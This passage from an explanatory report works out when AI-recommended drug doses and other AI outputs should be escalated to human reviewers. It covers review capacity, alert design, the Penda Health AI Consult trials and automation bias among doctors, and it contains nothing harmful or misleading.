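Published versions of the rule replace the catch rate with r, the probability that the answer is still wrong after review. Lonkar would escalate when p < 1 − r − c/C. Shaikh's paper uses an equivalent rule at the last step of the small model's work, and the river study's rule is also equivalent if both kinds of error cost the same. If a reviewer is right 95% of the time and C is 20c, the threshold is 95% − 5% = 90%. This version suits a reviewer who works out the answer from scratch, as a pharmacist might for a premature baby, and who is equally likely to make a mistake whether the AI was right or wrong. The version with the catch rate suits a pharmacist who checks the AI's dose and changes it only if something looks wrong.

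Both versions send fewer cases to a worse reviewer. At a catch rate of 30%, the threshold falls to 83%, and at 5% it reaches zero because no review is worth the pharmacist's time. This is a sensible use of that time, but it does nothing to protect patients. A hospital with a catch rate this low should improve its reviews or add another safeguard. For methotrexate, a catch rate of 60% lowers the threshold only from 99.9% to 99.8%, but pharmacists would still miss four in ten of the wrong doses they reviewed.

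Human review can reduce overall accuracy. Yu and colleagues show that escalating a group of cases improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on those cases. Because missing a warm day was such a serious error, their system escalated many predictions that were probably right, and the model was correct on 93% of the escalated days. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time reduced overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. The simulated reviewers were equally likely to err on any day, but real reviewers would probably make more mistakes on the hard days, which are the ones a system is supposed to send them.

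### How many alerts to expect

A hospital also needs to know how many alerts a threshold will produce. Suppose that 50 of the day's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that a detector flags 80% of wrong doses and 10% of right ones. It raises 40 correct alerts and 95 false alarms:

alerts = (0.80 × 50) + (0.10 × 950) = 40 + 95 = 135

precision = 40 ÷ 135 = 30%

The other 10 wrong doses raise no alert. As with the pill bottles, the same detector has lower precision when errors are rarer.

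| Wrong doses, of 1,000 | Correct alerts | False alarms | All alerts | Precision | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 135 | 30% | 10 |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 114 | 14% | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 99.5 | 103.5 | 4% | 1 |

When errors fall by 90%, the number of alerts falls by less than a quarter, because most alerts are for sound doses. A pharmacist given a much better model would therefore notice mainly that the alerts had become less useful.

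With C = 20c and a catch rate of 60%, reviewing the 135 alerts costs 135c and corrects 24 errors, preventing 480c of harm. With only five wrong doses a day, the reviews cost about 104c and correct 2.4 errors, preventing 48c of harm, so the hospital should make the detector stricter. But if each error cost 1,000c, the same reviews would prevent 2,400c of harm. Alerts with a precision of 4% are therefore worth reviewing for methotrexate but not for laxatives.

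Thresholds that account for the harm of each kind of error can produce far more false alarms than conventional ones. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested such thresholds in computer security. Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) decide whether to investigate each warning of a possible attack or close it. If a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, they should investigate when the probability of an attack is at least 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or 9.1%. The rule for the pharmacist would give 10%. The figures differ because Chowdhury and Tanvir count the burden of an investigation only when it finds nothing, whereas a pharmacist's review takes time either way.

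Researchers applied three thresholds to a public collection of network records, using two kinds of classifier. The penalty was ten points for each missed attack and one point for each false alarm.

| Classifier | Investigate when the probability of attack is at least | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
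| Logistic regression | 9.1%, after calibration | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | 9.1%, after calibration | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The cost fell to about a sixth of its level at the 50% threshold with one classifier and a fifteenth with the other. Chowdhury and Tanvir present the three thresholds as three ways of showing confidence to an analyst, but no analysts took part. A program applied each threshold as a fixed rule. Chowdhury and Tanvir assume that an analyst who sees raw confidence scores would wait for 70%, and the 40-person trial that could test this is planned but hasn't been run. The results are therefore evidence about thresholds, not displays, and they can't separate the effect of the lower threshold from the effect of calibration, because both changed at once.

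The study also includes a safety rule that escalates any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, even if it is below the threshold. With a threshold of 9.1%, this rule has no effect because those alerts would be escalated anyway. A more serious problem is that the calculation doesn't limit the number of false alarms to what analysts have time to investigate, even though false alarms rose by half or more.

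### When there are more alerts than time

Reviewing the hospital's 135 alerts at 6 minutes each takes 13.5 hours. One pharmacist with 7 hours for reviews can review 70 of them, leaving 65 unreviewed. Ten an hour is already more than the average that process plants aim for. A pharmacist who reviews the alerts in the order they arrive will see about 21 of the 40 errors that the detector flagged and correct about 12.

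The hospital has to count capacity day by day. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) points out that balancing people's work over a month isn't the same as balancing it daily. If a pharmacist can review 70 alerts a day, and 40 arrive on Sunday and 100 on Monday, the average is within capacity, but the pharmacist still has 30 too many on Monday.

Even 70 alerts a day would be too many if they had to wait. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses queueing theory to model people who review AI output. Once work arrives as fast as the reviewers can do it, the queue grows without limit, and waits become long well before that point. If alerts arrive at random and every review takes exactly 6 minutes, the paper's formula gives an average wait of 12 minutes when reviews fill 80% of the pharmacist's time, 27 minutes at 90% and 57 minutes at 95%.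 Waits are longer if some reviews take much longer than others. The hospital's alert register allows only an hour for an alert about a patient unlike those in the training records, so at 95% the pharmacist would miss many of those deadlines.

A queue also changes the threshold, because c now includes the delay to every other alert as well as the pharmacist's six minutes. In the queueing model, a reviewer minimising total cost checks less as the queue grows. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky outputs more common in one worked example, the minimum risk of error that triggered a check rose from 11% to 33%. The reviewer therefore skips riskier outputs just when more of the advice is wrong. This result comes from a mathematical model of an ideal reviewer, not from observing real ones, but it suggests that telling overworked staff to be more careful won't help much.

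The simplest way for the hospital to close the gap is to alert on fewer doses. Suppose a stricter setting flags 60% of wrong doses and 4% of sound ones. It raises 30 correct alerts and 38 false alarms, and one pharmacist can review all 68. The pharmacist corrects 18 errors instead of 12, although the detector misses 20 instead of 10.

Another way is to keep all 135 alerts and rank them by how much harm a review is likely to prevent. The expected saving from each review is h × (1 − p) × C − c. The examples below show this saving for four invented doses, with a catch rate of 60%.

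| Dose | Model's confidence | Cost of an uncorrected error | Expected saving from a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digoxin | 92% | 200c | 8.6c |
| Methotrexate | 99% | 1,000c | 5.0c |
| Warfarin | 85% | 20c | 0.8c |
| Laxative | 60% | 2c | −0.5c |

Ranking by confidence alone would put the laxative first and the methotrexate last. Yu and colleagues prove that, when there is time for only a fixed number of reviews, the best policy is to review the cases where review reduces expected loss the most, and stop when further reviews would not reduce it. Each extra review therefore helps no more than the one before it. The proof covers a batch of cases that are all available at once. *Beyond predictive metrics* simulates a similar setting, in which a healthcare provider takes the two highest-ranked patients each day. But drug orders arrive all day with different deadlines, so the hospital would have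 to keep re-sorting the list and sometimes review a less important dose first because it is due sooner.

How well ranking works depends on the score used. In tests on image analysis, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) compared ways of choosing which 10% of each model's output to send for review. The best removed 43% of errors and the worst 15%. In the river study, different scores did best at different review rates. The hospital should therefore compare scores at the review rate it can staff, which is 7% of doses with one pharmacist.

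The hospital could also divide alerts into tiers, with a full review for the 45 most worrying and a quick check of a minute and a half for the other 90. This would take 6.75 hours in total. The quick checks will catch fewer errors, but somebody will look at every flagged dose. Some alerts may not need a pharmacist at first. If a kidney result is missing, for example, the system can request a new one from the ward and involve the pharmacist when it arrives.

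Finally, the hospital could pay for a second pharmacist. The table compares these options for a day with 50 wrong doses. It assumes that a pharmacist catches 60% of the wrong doses given a full review and 30% of those given a quick check. Those rates are invented, as are the numbers of wrong doses that reach the pharmacist under ranking and tiers.

| Option | Hours of review | Wrong doses reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors left, of 50 |
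|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pharmacist, alerts in order of arrival | 7.0 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 37.6 |
| One pharmacist, stricter alerts | 6.8 | 30 | 18.0 | 32.0 |
| One pharmacist, ranked by expected saving | 7.0 | 28 | 16.8, including the most harmful | 33.2 |
| One pharmacist, full reviews and quick checks | 6.75 | 22 in full, 18 quickly | 18.6 | 31.4 |
| Two pharmacists | 13.5 | 40 | 24.0 | 26.0 |

Two pharmacists do 67 more reviews than one pharmacist with stricter alerts, and correct six more errors. At C = 20c, the extra reviews prevent 120c of harm for 67c of work, so the second pharmacist is worth paying for. But raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% on the 68 stricter alerts would also correct 24 errors, without a second salary. And two pharmacists who spend 13.5 of their 14 hours on reviews would have a long queue for much of the day.

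Ranking and stricter alerts can both hide a shortage of staff. Lonkar proposes setting the highest acceptable error rate and the available review time in advance, then looking for a threshold that satisfies both. If there isn't one, the system isn't ready to let any recommendations through without review, and the hospital shouldn't relax the limits after seeing the results. Claims about a model's benefits should also account for limited review time. Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, propose reporting the benefit achievable with the resources available, which for this hospital means the benefit of 70 reviews rather than 135.

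### Letting a language model decide when to escalate

Instead of setting a threshold, a hospital could ask a language model to decide which doses a pharmacist should review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make this kind of decision, using five sets of recorded human decisions: whether guests kept or cancelled hotel bookings, whether a lender approved loans, whether readers judged comments toxic, which of two films a viewer preferred, and whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. The last set served only as an extra check, because ethical dilemmas aren't typical work for an AI system.

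For each case, the model first made a prediction. It usually also received a hint giving the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases, such as 91%. The model then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the accuracy in the hint and estimated the level at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The basic rule, 1 − c/C, shows how serious an error would have to be to justify each threshold.

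| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1c |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3c |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3c |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7c |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11c |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13c |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% is extrapolated from the trend line, and means that the model would escalate more than half of cases even if its predictions were always right. The prompts in this part of the study didn't mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But if a hospital replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, its threshold would change from one that roughly suits a setting where an error is as bad as eleven reviews to one that suits a setting where an error is as bad as two, without anyone deciding to change it. Neither a model's size nor its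 developer predicted its threshold.

Most models also overestimated their own accuracy. The researchers removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its accuracy from how often it escalated. Of 304 pairs of a model and a type of case, 201 (66%) were overconfident. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but on particular types of case its estimate ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 too high. Overconfidence didn't predict a low threshold either, since Mixtral 8x7B was overconfident but escalated almost everything.

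The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% confidence the right threshold for answering. They also tried letting the models reason longer first. The table shows how often each model made the better choice by this measure.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
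| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

According to the paper's introduction, stating the costs has no effect on its own. That is roughly true of Qwen3.5-9B, but GPT-5-mini improved by 11 percentage points. Even with both changes, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice in about one case in eight.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the desired behaviour, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice almost 100% of the time, including on the film data, which it hadn't trained on, and at cost ratios from 2 to 50. Without the hint, it made the right choice about 84% of the time, because it made up an accuracy figure, usually between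 75% and 85%, and did the calculation correctly with the wrong number. At a cost ratio of 4, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

So the training taught the model to apply the formula, not to judge its own accuracy. Ordinary software can apply the same formula in one line of code, without training or errors. The hospital would do better to estimate accuracy from checked doses and keep the threshold outside the model, where an update can't change it. The study's models were not at the frontier of 2026, and newer ones may make better choices, but the hospital would still have to measure the implicit threshold of every new version.

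### When the costs are disputed or unknown

A pharmacist can estimate the cost of a review by timing it, but there is no reference figure for the cost of a wrong dose. Doctors, managers and patients may give very different figures, and some will refuse to put a price on harm. It can help to ask them how many reviews they would do to correct one error. Someone who answers "about twenty" has set the cost of an error at twenty times the cost of a review (C = 20c) without having to name a sum of money.

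The hospital may also find that the disagreement doesn't matter. The table compares the two alert settings from the example, with 68 and 135 alerts a day. It assumes a catch rate of 60% and enough staff to review every alert.

| Cost of an uncorrected error | Net saving with 68 alerts | Net saving with 135 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 5c | 22c | −15c |
| 10c | 112c | 105c |
| 20c | 292c | 345c |
| 50c | 832c | 1,065c |

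The two settings are equally good if one error is as bad as about 11 reviews. Doctors who disagree about this number need to settle it only if their estimates fall on opposite sides of 11, such as 5 and 20. They could perhaps do so by using different settings for different drugs. Doctors who say 20 and 50 should both prefer the setting with 135 alerts.

Medical researchers call a more formal version of this decision-curve analysis. They plot a model's net benefit at every plausible threshold and compare it with the alternatives, including treating everyone and treating no one. *A machine learning approach to predict intravenous immunoglobulin resistance* gives the usual formula:

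net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × t/(1 − t)

N is the number of patients and t is the threshold, the probability at which a doctor would act. The paper treats t as subjective, since a doctor who worries more about the disease will act at a lower probability than one who worries more about the treatment. It compared models that predict which children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, won't respond to the standard treatment. One model had the greatest net benefit at every threshold above about 13%, so a doctor who would act at 20% and one who would act at 40% could agree on which model to use. But *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in heart surgery, reports that few studies in that field carry out this analysis.

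The hospital can also start from the number of alerts it can handle, as *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* does for an alert about end-of-life care. The hospital then doesn't have to agree on how many reviews preventing an error is worth, but its limit still implies a number. Suppose it ranks its warfarin alerts from least to most confident, and the last one the pharmacist has time to review each day has a confidence of 85%. With a catch rate of 60%, stopping there makes sense only if preventing an error is worth no more than 1 ÷ (0.6 × 0.15), or about 11 reviews. If the pharmacists think that preventing a wrong warfarin dose is worth at least 20 reviews, the hospital has too few pharmacists.

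## Presenting the alert to the supervisor

The threshold determines which doses the pharmacist reviews, but how many errors those reviews catch also depends on when and how the alert appears. An alert that arrives after the nurse has given the drug is too late to stop the dose, and one that looks like forty others is easy to dismiss. The hospital has to decide when to raise an alert, whether it should interrupt, how many severity levels to use, how to word it, and whether to show the AI's dose at all.

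Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, made most of these choices for a system called AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who treat almost every kind of illness after three years of training and a fourth as supervised interns. At Penda the clinician chooses the treatment and the AI checks it, which reverses the roles in the pharmacy, but Penda had the same difficulty getting a busy person to stop for the right cases.

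### From fixed rules to a background check

Penda's first system, from 2019 and 2020, used decision trees rather than AI to remind clinicians, within the electronic record, how to treat some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to national guidelines rose to over 90%, from a national baseline of 40%, although Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time. The rules worked well where they applied, but Penda's clinicians see far more conditions than the rules covered.

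In February 2024, Penda added a language model that commented on a visit when the clinician clicked a button. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases, gave 85 of the responses one of the top two scores on a five-point scale, and judged none unsafe. But clinicians used the button in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

A more basic weakness of a check that runs only on request is that a confident mistake may never reach the model, because clinicians are most likely to ask when they feel unsure. A pharmacist who had to click a button for a second opinion would probably do so for the premature baby but not for the methotrexate.

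The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 runs in the background of every visit. It checks the record at several points, from the first complaint and vital signs to the diagnosis and treatment, and gives each check a colour. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the decision or keep it.

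### When to alert

Penda chose to run the check when the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, and moves to another one. If the check runs earlier, the model comments on half-finished notes. Penda had first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but in testing this was too late. The clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient by then, and it was awkward to take it back.

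This rule could unexpectedly cause a loop of red alerts. If a red alert about an earlier stage appeared while a clinician was writing notes, the clinician had to leave the notes field to acknowledge it. The system then treated the notes as finished and checked them. Because they were incomplete, the check could produce another red alert, and acknowledging that one could start the cycle again. Engineers found the loop in testing and stopped acknowledgements from triggering a check.

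Other timing problems appeared only in real clinics. As more clinicians used the system at once, responses slowed until they arrived too late to be useful. Penda's staff discovered this by watching clinicians work, and engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also considered speed more important than the extra ability of slower "reasoning" models. Some clinicians wrote up their visits afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine, so Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit.

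For the pharmacy, this suggests checking a dose when the order arrives, not when the pharmacist clicks "approve". At that point, the pharmacist hasn't committed to a decision or told the ward to expect the drug. The system should also repeat the check if a relevant test result arrives before the nurse gives the dose. If a kidney test result at 4 pm shows that the digoxin dose approved at 3 pm is too high, there is still time to stop it before it is due at 6 pm.

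### Whether to interrupt

Supervisors who have to acknowledge a pop-up alert may still not change their decisions. Penda randomly assigned half of its clinicians to use AI Consult. For the others, the system ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown, so the two groups could be compared. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check of some part of the visit was still red. At the start, this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who had to acknowledge the pop-ups did little better than those who never saw them.

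Part of the reason was technical. In the first weeks the pop-ups did not always appear, and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them. During that period a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the system produced several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. Nobody could establish whether the clinician saw them. A hospital should therefore record when the software generates each alert, when it appears on a screen, and who opens it.

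Penda then made the system more reliable and began coaching its clinicians. It also told each clinician how many of their visits ended in red and how they ranked among their colleagues. The share left in red fell to 20% in the group with alerts and stayed at 40% in the other group. Because the repairs and the coaching came close together, the study can't show how much each contributed.

The hospital can often avoid interrupting the pharmacist, because it controls whether a dose leaves the pharmacy. If the system takes a doubtful dose out of the batch that the pharmacist signs off, the dose can't go out by accident, and the pharmacist can review it after finishing the current order. A pop-up is necessary only when the alert can't wait that long. The table applies this rule to the four alerts in the register. The times given for the pop-ups are invented.

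| Alert | Time available | What the pharmacist sees |
|---|---|---|
| Daily methotrexate for arthritis | 4 hours | Top of the list, then a pop-up if nobody opens it within 2 hours |
| Digoxin without a recent kidney result | 3 hours | Near the top, then a pop-up if nobody opens it within 1 hour |
| Patient unlike those in the training records | 1 hour | A pop-up at once |
| Low confidence in a warfarin dose | 6 hours | On the list, with no pop-up unless the dose is nearly due |

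The methotrexate alert is the most serious of the four but doesn't need to interrupt anyone immediately, because the tablets can't harm the patient while the pharmacy still has them. An alert does need to interrupt someone if the patient needs the drug at once, because holding an emergency antibiotic while someone works through a list could do more harm than the doubtful dose.

### How many levels of severity

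The first design of AI Consult had only red pop-ups. Testers found that many useful comments were too minor for a pop-up, so Penda added the yellow bell. It added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing would wait in case an alert was coming.

Each alert level should prompt a different response. The register has three levels (critical, high and medium), but if critical and high alerts open the same pop-up, the pharmacist has only two levels in practice. Using five levels, each a different shade of orange, would be worse because nobody could remember what to do differently for each.

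Setting the boundaries between levels took Penda longer than choosing the colours. The model's instructions set these boundaries with written definitions and examples of red, yellow and green cases. Penda made missing vital signs a red alert because a clinician can't choose tests or make a diagnosis safely without them. At first, it also made gaps in the patient's history a red alert, but these alerts appeared far too often. The missing details were reasonable to ask about, but collecting them all would have required Penda's clinicians to change how they work. Penda loosened the criteria, and later stopped the model from asking for tests that its clinics don't offer.

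Such adjustments can reduce the number of alerts without making the system better, so it helps to check whether the alert levels correspond to real differences in risk. Korom and colleagues had doctors look for errors in a sample of visits and compared the doctors' ratings with the final colour. The table shows the share of visits with an error.

| Final colour | History | Tests ordered | Diagnosis | Treatment |
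|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33% | 29% | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 23% | 33% | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 15% | 31% | 21% | 34% |

For history, diagnosis and treatment, visits marked red had more errors than those marked yellow, and those marked yellow had more than those marked green. For tests, the colours were unrelated to errors, so supervisors had no reason to pay more attention to a red alert about a missing blood test than to a green tick.

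The green row is the most worrying because doctors found an error in a third of the treatments that the system had marked as raising no concerns. A clinician who takes the tick as approval may stop looking for errors, an omission that good alerts can encourage. The hospital could keep the benefit of the tick by labelling it "check complete", since the pharmacist only needs to know that no alert is still coming.

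If the hospital used the plants' priority targets, about 3 of a pharmacist's 68 daily alerts would be critical, 10 high and 54 medium. The right numbers depend on the drugs, but a hospital that gets 30 critical alerts a day should check whether it defines "critical" too broadly before blaming its doctors.

### Whether AI Consult reduced errors

The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April (the two groups add up to 39,579, so one of the figures may be a misprint). A panel of 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the written record, without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. After the first month, clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. In absolute terms, about 6 fewer visits in 100 had a diagnostic error and about 7 fewer had a treatment error.

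In the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. The 13% reduction is therefore the effect of alerts combined with repairs, coaching and comparisons with colleagues, and a hospital that installs only the software shouldn't expect the same.

The median visit also took longer with AI Consult (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes). If the mean difference is similar to the difference in medians, Penda spent roughly 48 minutes of clinicians' time for each visit in which it avoided a treatment error. That may well be worth it, but a hospital should account for the time a review takes when it sets its threshold.

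The people who ran the study had an interest in the result. They work for Penda, which built AI Consult; for OpenAI, which supplies its model; or for Nairobi County. OpenAI also paid for the study, chose the doctors on the panel, and took part in the analysis. The doctors didn't know which group each visit came from, which guards against some bias, but pairs who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error.

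A randomised trial with more independent leadership followed almost immediately. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's clinics between April and July 2025 and published the results in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the research. Two of the trial's authors, however, hold stock options in Penda.

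The trial measured treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Within 14 days, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians used AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The difference was not statistically significant.

A press report said failures decreased by 23%, although the unadjusted percentages show a slight increase. The figure probably comes from the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, which means the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult after allowing for differences between clinics and clinicians. The adjustment is reasonable because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common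 at clinics with a higher share of AI Consult patients, the unadjusted percentages would make the system look worse than it was. But the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, or from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show that failures decreased.

The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, and few changes to a clinic's software are likely to halve the failure rate. Their estimate of the effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

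A panel of family doctors rated treatment plans more highly when clinicians had used AI Consult. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high, and ratings of diagnoses and notes improved by similar amounts. However, clinicians could copy the system's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in what they wrote rather than in the care they gave.

### A red alert in one visit in three

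During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which a first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who didn't. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the system pointed them out. They may also have learned what the model looks for in a record, since their notes grew longer. At the end of the study, more than a third of their visits still produced an alert designed to stop the clinician.

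At 16 minutes a visit, a clinician sees fewer than four patients an hour, so red alerts in a third of visits would mean only one or two an hour. The study's figures also imply that the panel's doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI Consult. If over half of treatments contain a meaningful error, interrupting a third of visits is defensible.

The hospital could not justify the same rate. If 350 of its 1,000 daily doses triggered a pop-up and only 50 doses were wrong, at least 300 of the pop-ups would be false alarms. Reviewing all 350 at six minutes each would take 35 hours of work a day.

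Even at Penda, a pop-up that appears in every third visit can't signal anything unusual. In the trial, a panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet clinicians followed the advice completely in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. The trial added no incentives to use the system, so these figures may be closer to what a hospital without a coaching programme would see.

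The panel judged the advice but didn't consider whether it deserved a pop-up. Advice to record a patient's blood pressure is safe and appropriate every time, but a clinician who sees it ten times a day will soon click through it, and perhaps through the next alert too. A problem this predictable is better fixed at its source. Penda could make vital signs a required field, so that a visit can't continue without them and no alert is needed. Industrial plants do much the same when they repair the few faulty alarms that produce most of their alerts.

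### Wording the alert

Here are two alerts for the same invented patient, whose digoxin order arrives at 3 pm on a Thursday. This is the bad one.

> **WARNING: LOW CONFIDENCE (71%)**
>
> This recommendation may be inaccurate. Please use your clinical judgement before proceeding.
>
> [OK]

And this is the good one.

> **Mary Otieno, 81, bed 14: digoxin 125 micrograms, due 6 pm**
>
> No kidney result since Monday, when her kidney function was falling. The AI based this dose on Monday's result.
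>
> If her kidneys are worse, digoxin could build up to a toxic level.
>
> Order a kidney test now. If there is no result by 5 pm, call the prescriber.
>
> [Order test] [Change dose] [Approve and give a reason]

The bad alert could apply to any drug and any patient, so the pharmacist has to search the record to find out what is wrong. Clicking "OK" is the quickest way to dismiss it. The alert also gives the supplier a convenient defence, because the pharmacist was told to use clinical judgement.

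The good alert is longer but probably takes less time to deal with. It contains the cause, consequence, response and time limit from the register, with this patient's details filled in. The 5 pm deadline gives the pharmacist, the doctor and the ward the hour they need before a 6 pm dose. Each button is an action the pharmacist might take, and one orders the test. The alert omits the confidence score because knowing it was 71% wouldn't change what the pharmacist should do next.

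AI Consult uses a similar structure. For each check, the model must return a colour, a reason for it, and an action for the clinician to consider. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the responses they rated, but they rated only one in eight. Some wanted the system to recommend locally available drugs. One complained that it "keeps on changing the approach of management". Another got a red alert for prescribing injections to patients who couldn't keep tablets down because of vomiting, even after recording the reason.

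An alert wastes time if it raises something the supervisor has already dealt with. If a pharmacist orders a kidney test at 3 pm for a patient taking digoxin, a second alert about the missing result adds nothing at 3:30, but it is useful at 5 pm if there is still no result.

In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested whether alerts work better when they account for what the listener knows. They recruited 114 people online, who each watched 24 changing numbers from four simulated drones and clicked on any that became critical. Each round lasted about 17 seconds. Beforehand, participants read a briefing that covered either most or few of the upcoming problems, and a voice assistant gave alerts during the round.

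For half of the participants, the assistant described problems in full ("drone 3, battery low") in the order they arose, and it often ran out of speaking time before reaching the later ones. For the other half, it used a model of what the listener had read. If the briefing had mentioned drone 3's battery, the assistant might say only "battery low", or skip the problem and use the time for one the listener didn't expect.

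People with the adapted alerts caught 85.8% of problems, compared with 78.5% for those with full alerts. Nearly all of the gain came in rounds where the briefing had covered little. In those rounds, the rates were 86.0% and 74.5%. When the briefing had covered most problems, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Das and colleagues say that the experiment can't isolate the effect of the wording, because the adapted assistant also chose different problems and raised them at different times. The results therefore don't establish that shorter alerts are better. The choice of problems probably mattered a great deal. The adapted assistant raised 94% of the problems missing from the briefing, whereas the full alerts covered only 38% of them and often repeated things people already knew.

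People found the right problem slightly less often after shortened alerts (95.3%) than after full ones (97.9%). That difference may be acceptable in a drone game, but a pharmacist with two patients on digoxin must never have to guess which one an alert is about. A hospital could safely shorten the explanation instead. A kidney specialist doesn't need a reminder that failing kidneys clear digoxin slowly, although a newly qualified pharmacist on the night shift might.

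In the experiment, the assistant had exact information about what each person had read. A hospital would have to infer what a pharmacist knows from their job and what they have already opened, and would sometimes be wrong. The alert should therefore always show the patient, drug, dose and deadline, with any explanation the pharmacist may not need one click away.

### Whether to show the recommendation

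When an alert warns the pharmacist that a dose may be wrong, it seems odd to display the dose beside it. The number is hard to ignore, and a pharmacist asked to check 5 mg may end up looking for reasons to accept it.

Training doesn't remove this tendency. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

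Participants could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, a publication that summarises medical research. Doctors given only sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That gap is an average across six cases, and both groups had sound advice in three of them. If the planted errors did not lower scores in those three, the gap in the other three was about 28 points.

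The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so part of the gap between the groups may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice misleading the other. To show that hiding a doubtful recommendation improves decisions, researchers would need a third group that saw no recommendation for the same cases.

A warning beside the advice may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up by the team that ran the first trial. This time, all 72 doctors used ChatGPT-5.1 and received planted errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The rating shown was the average from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others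 (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

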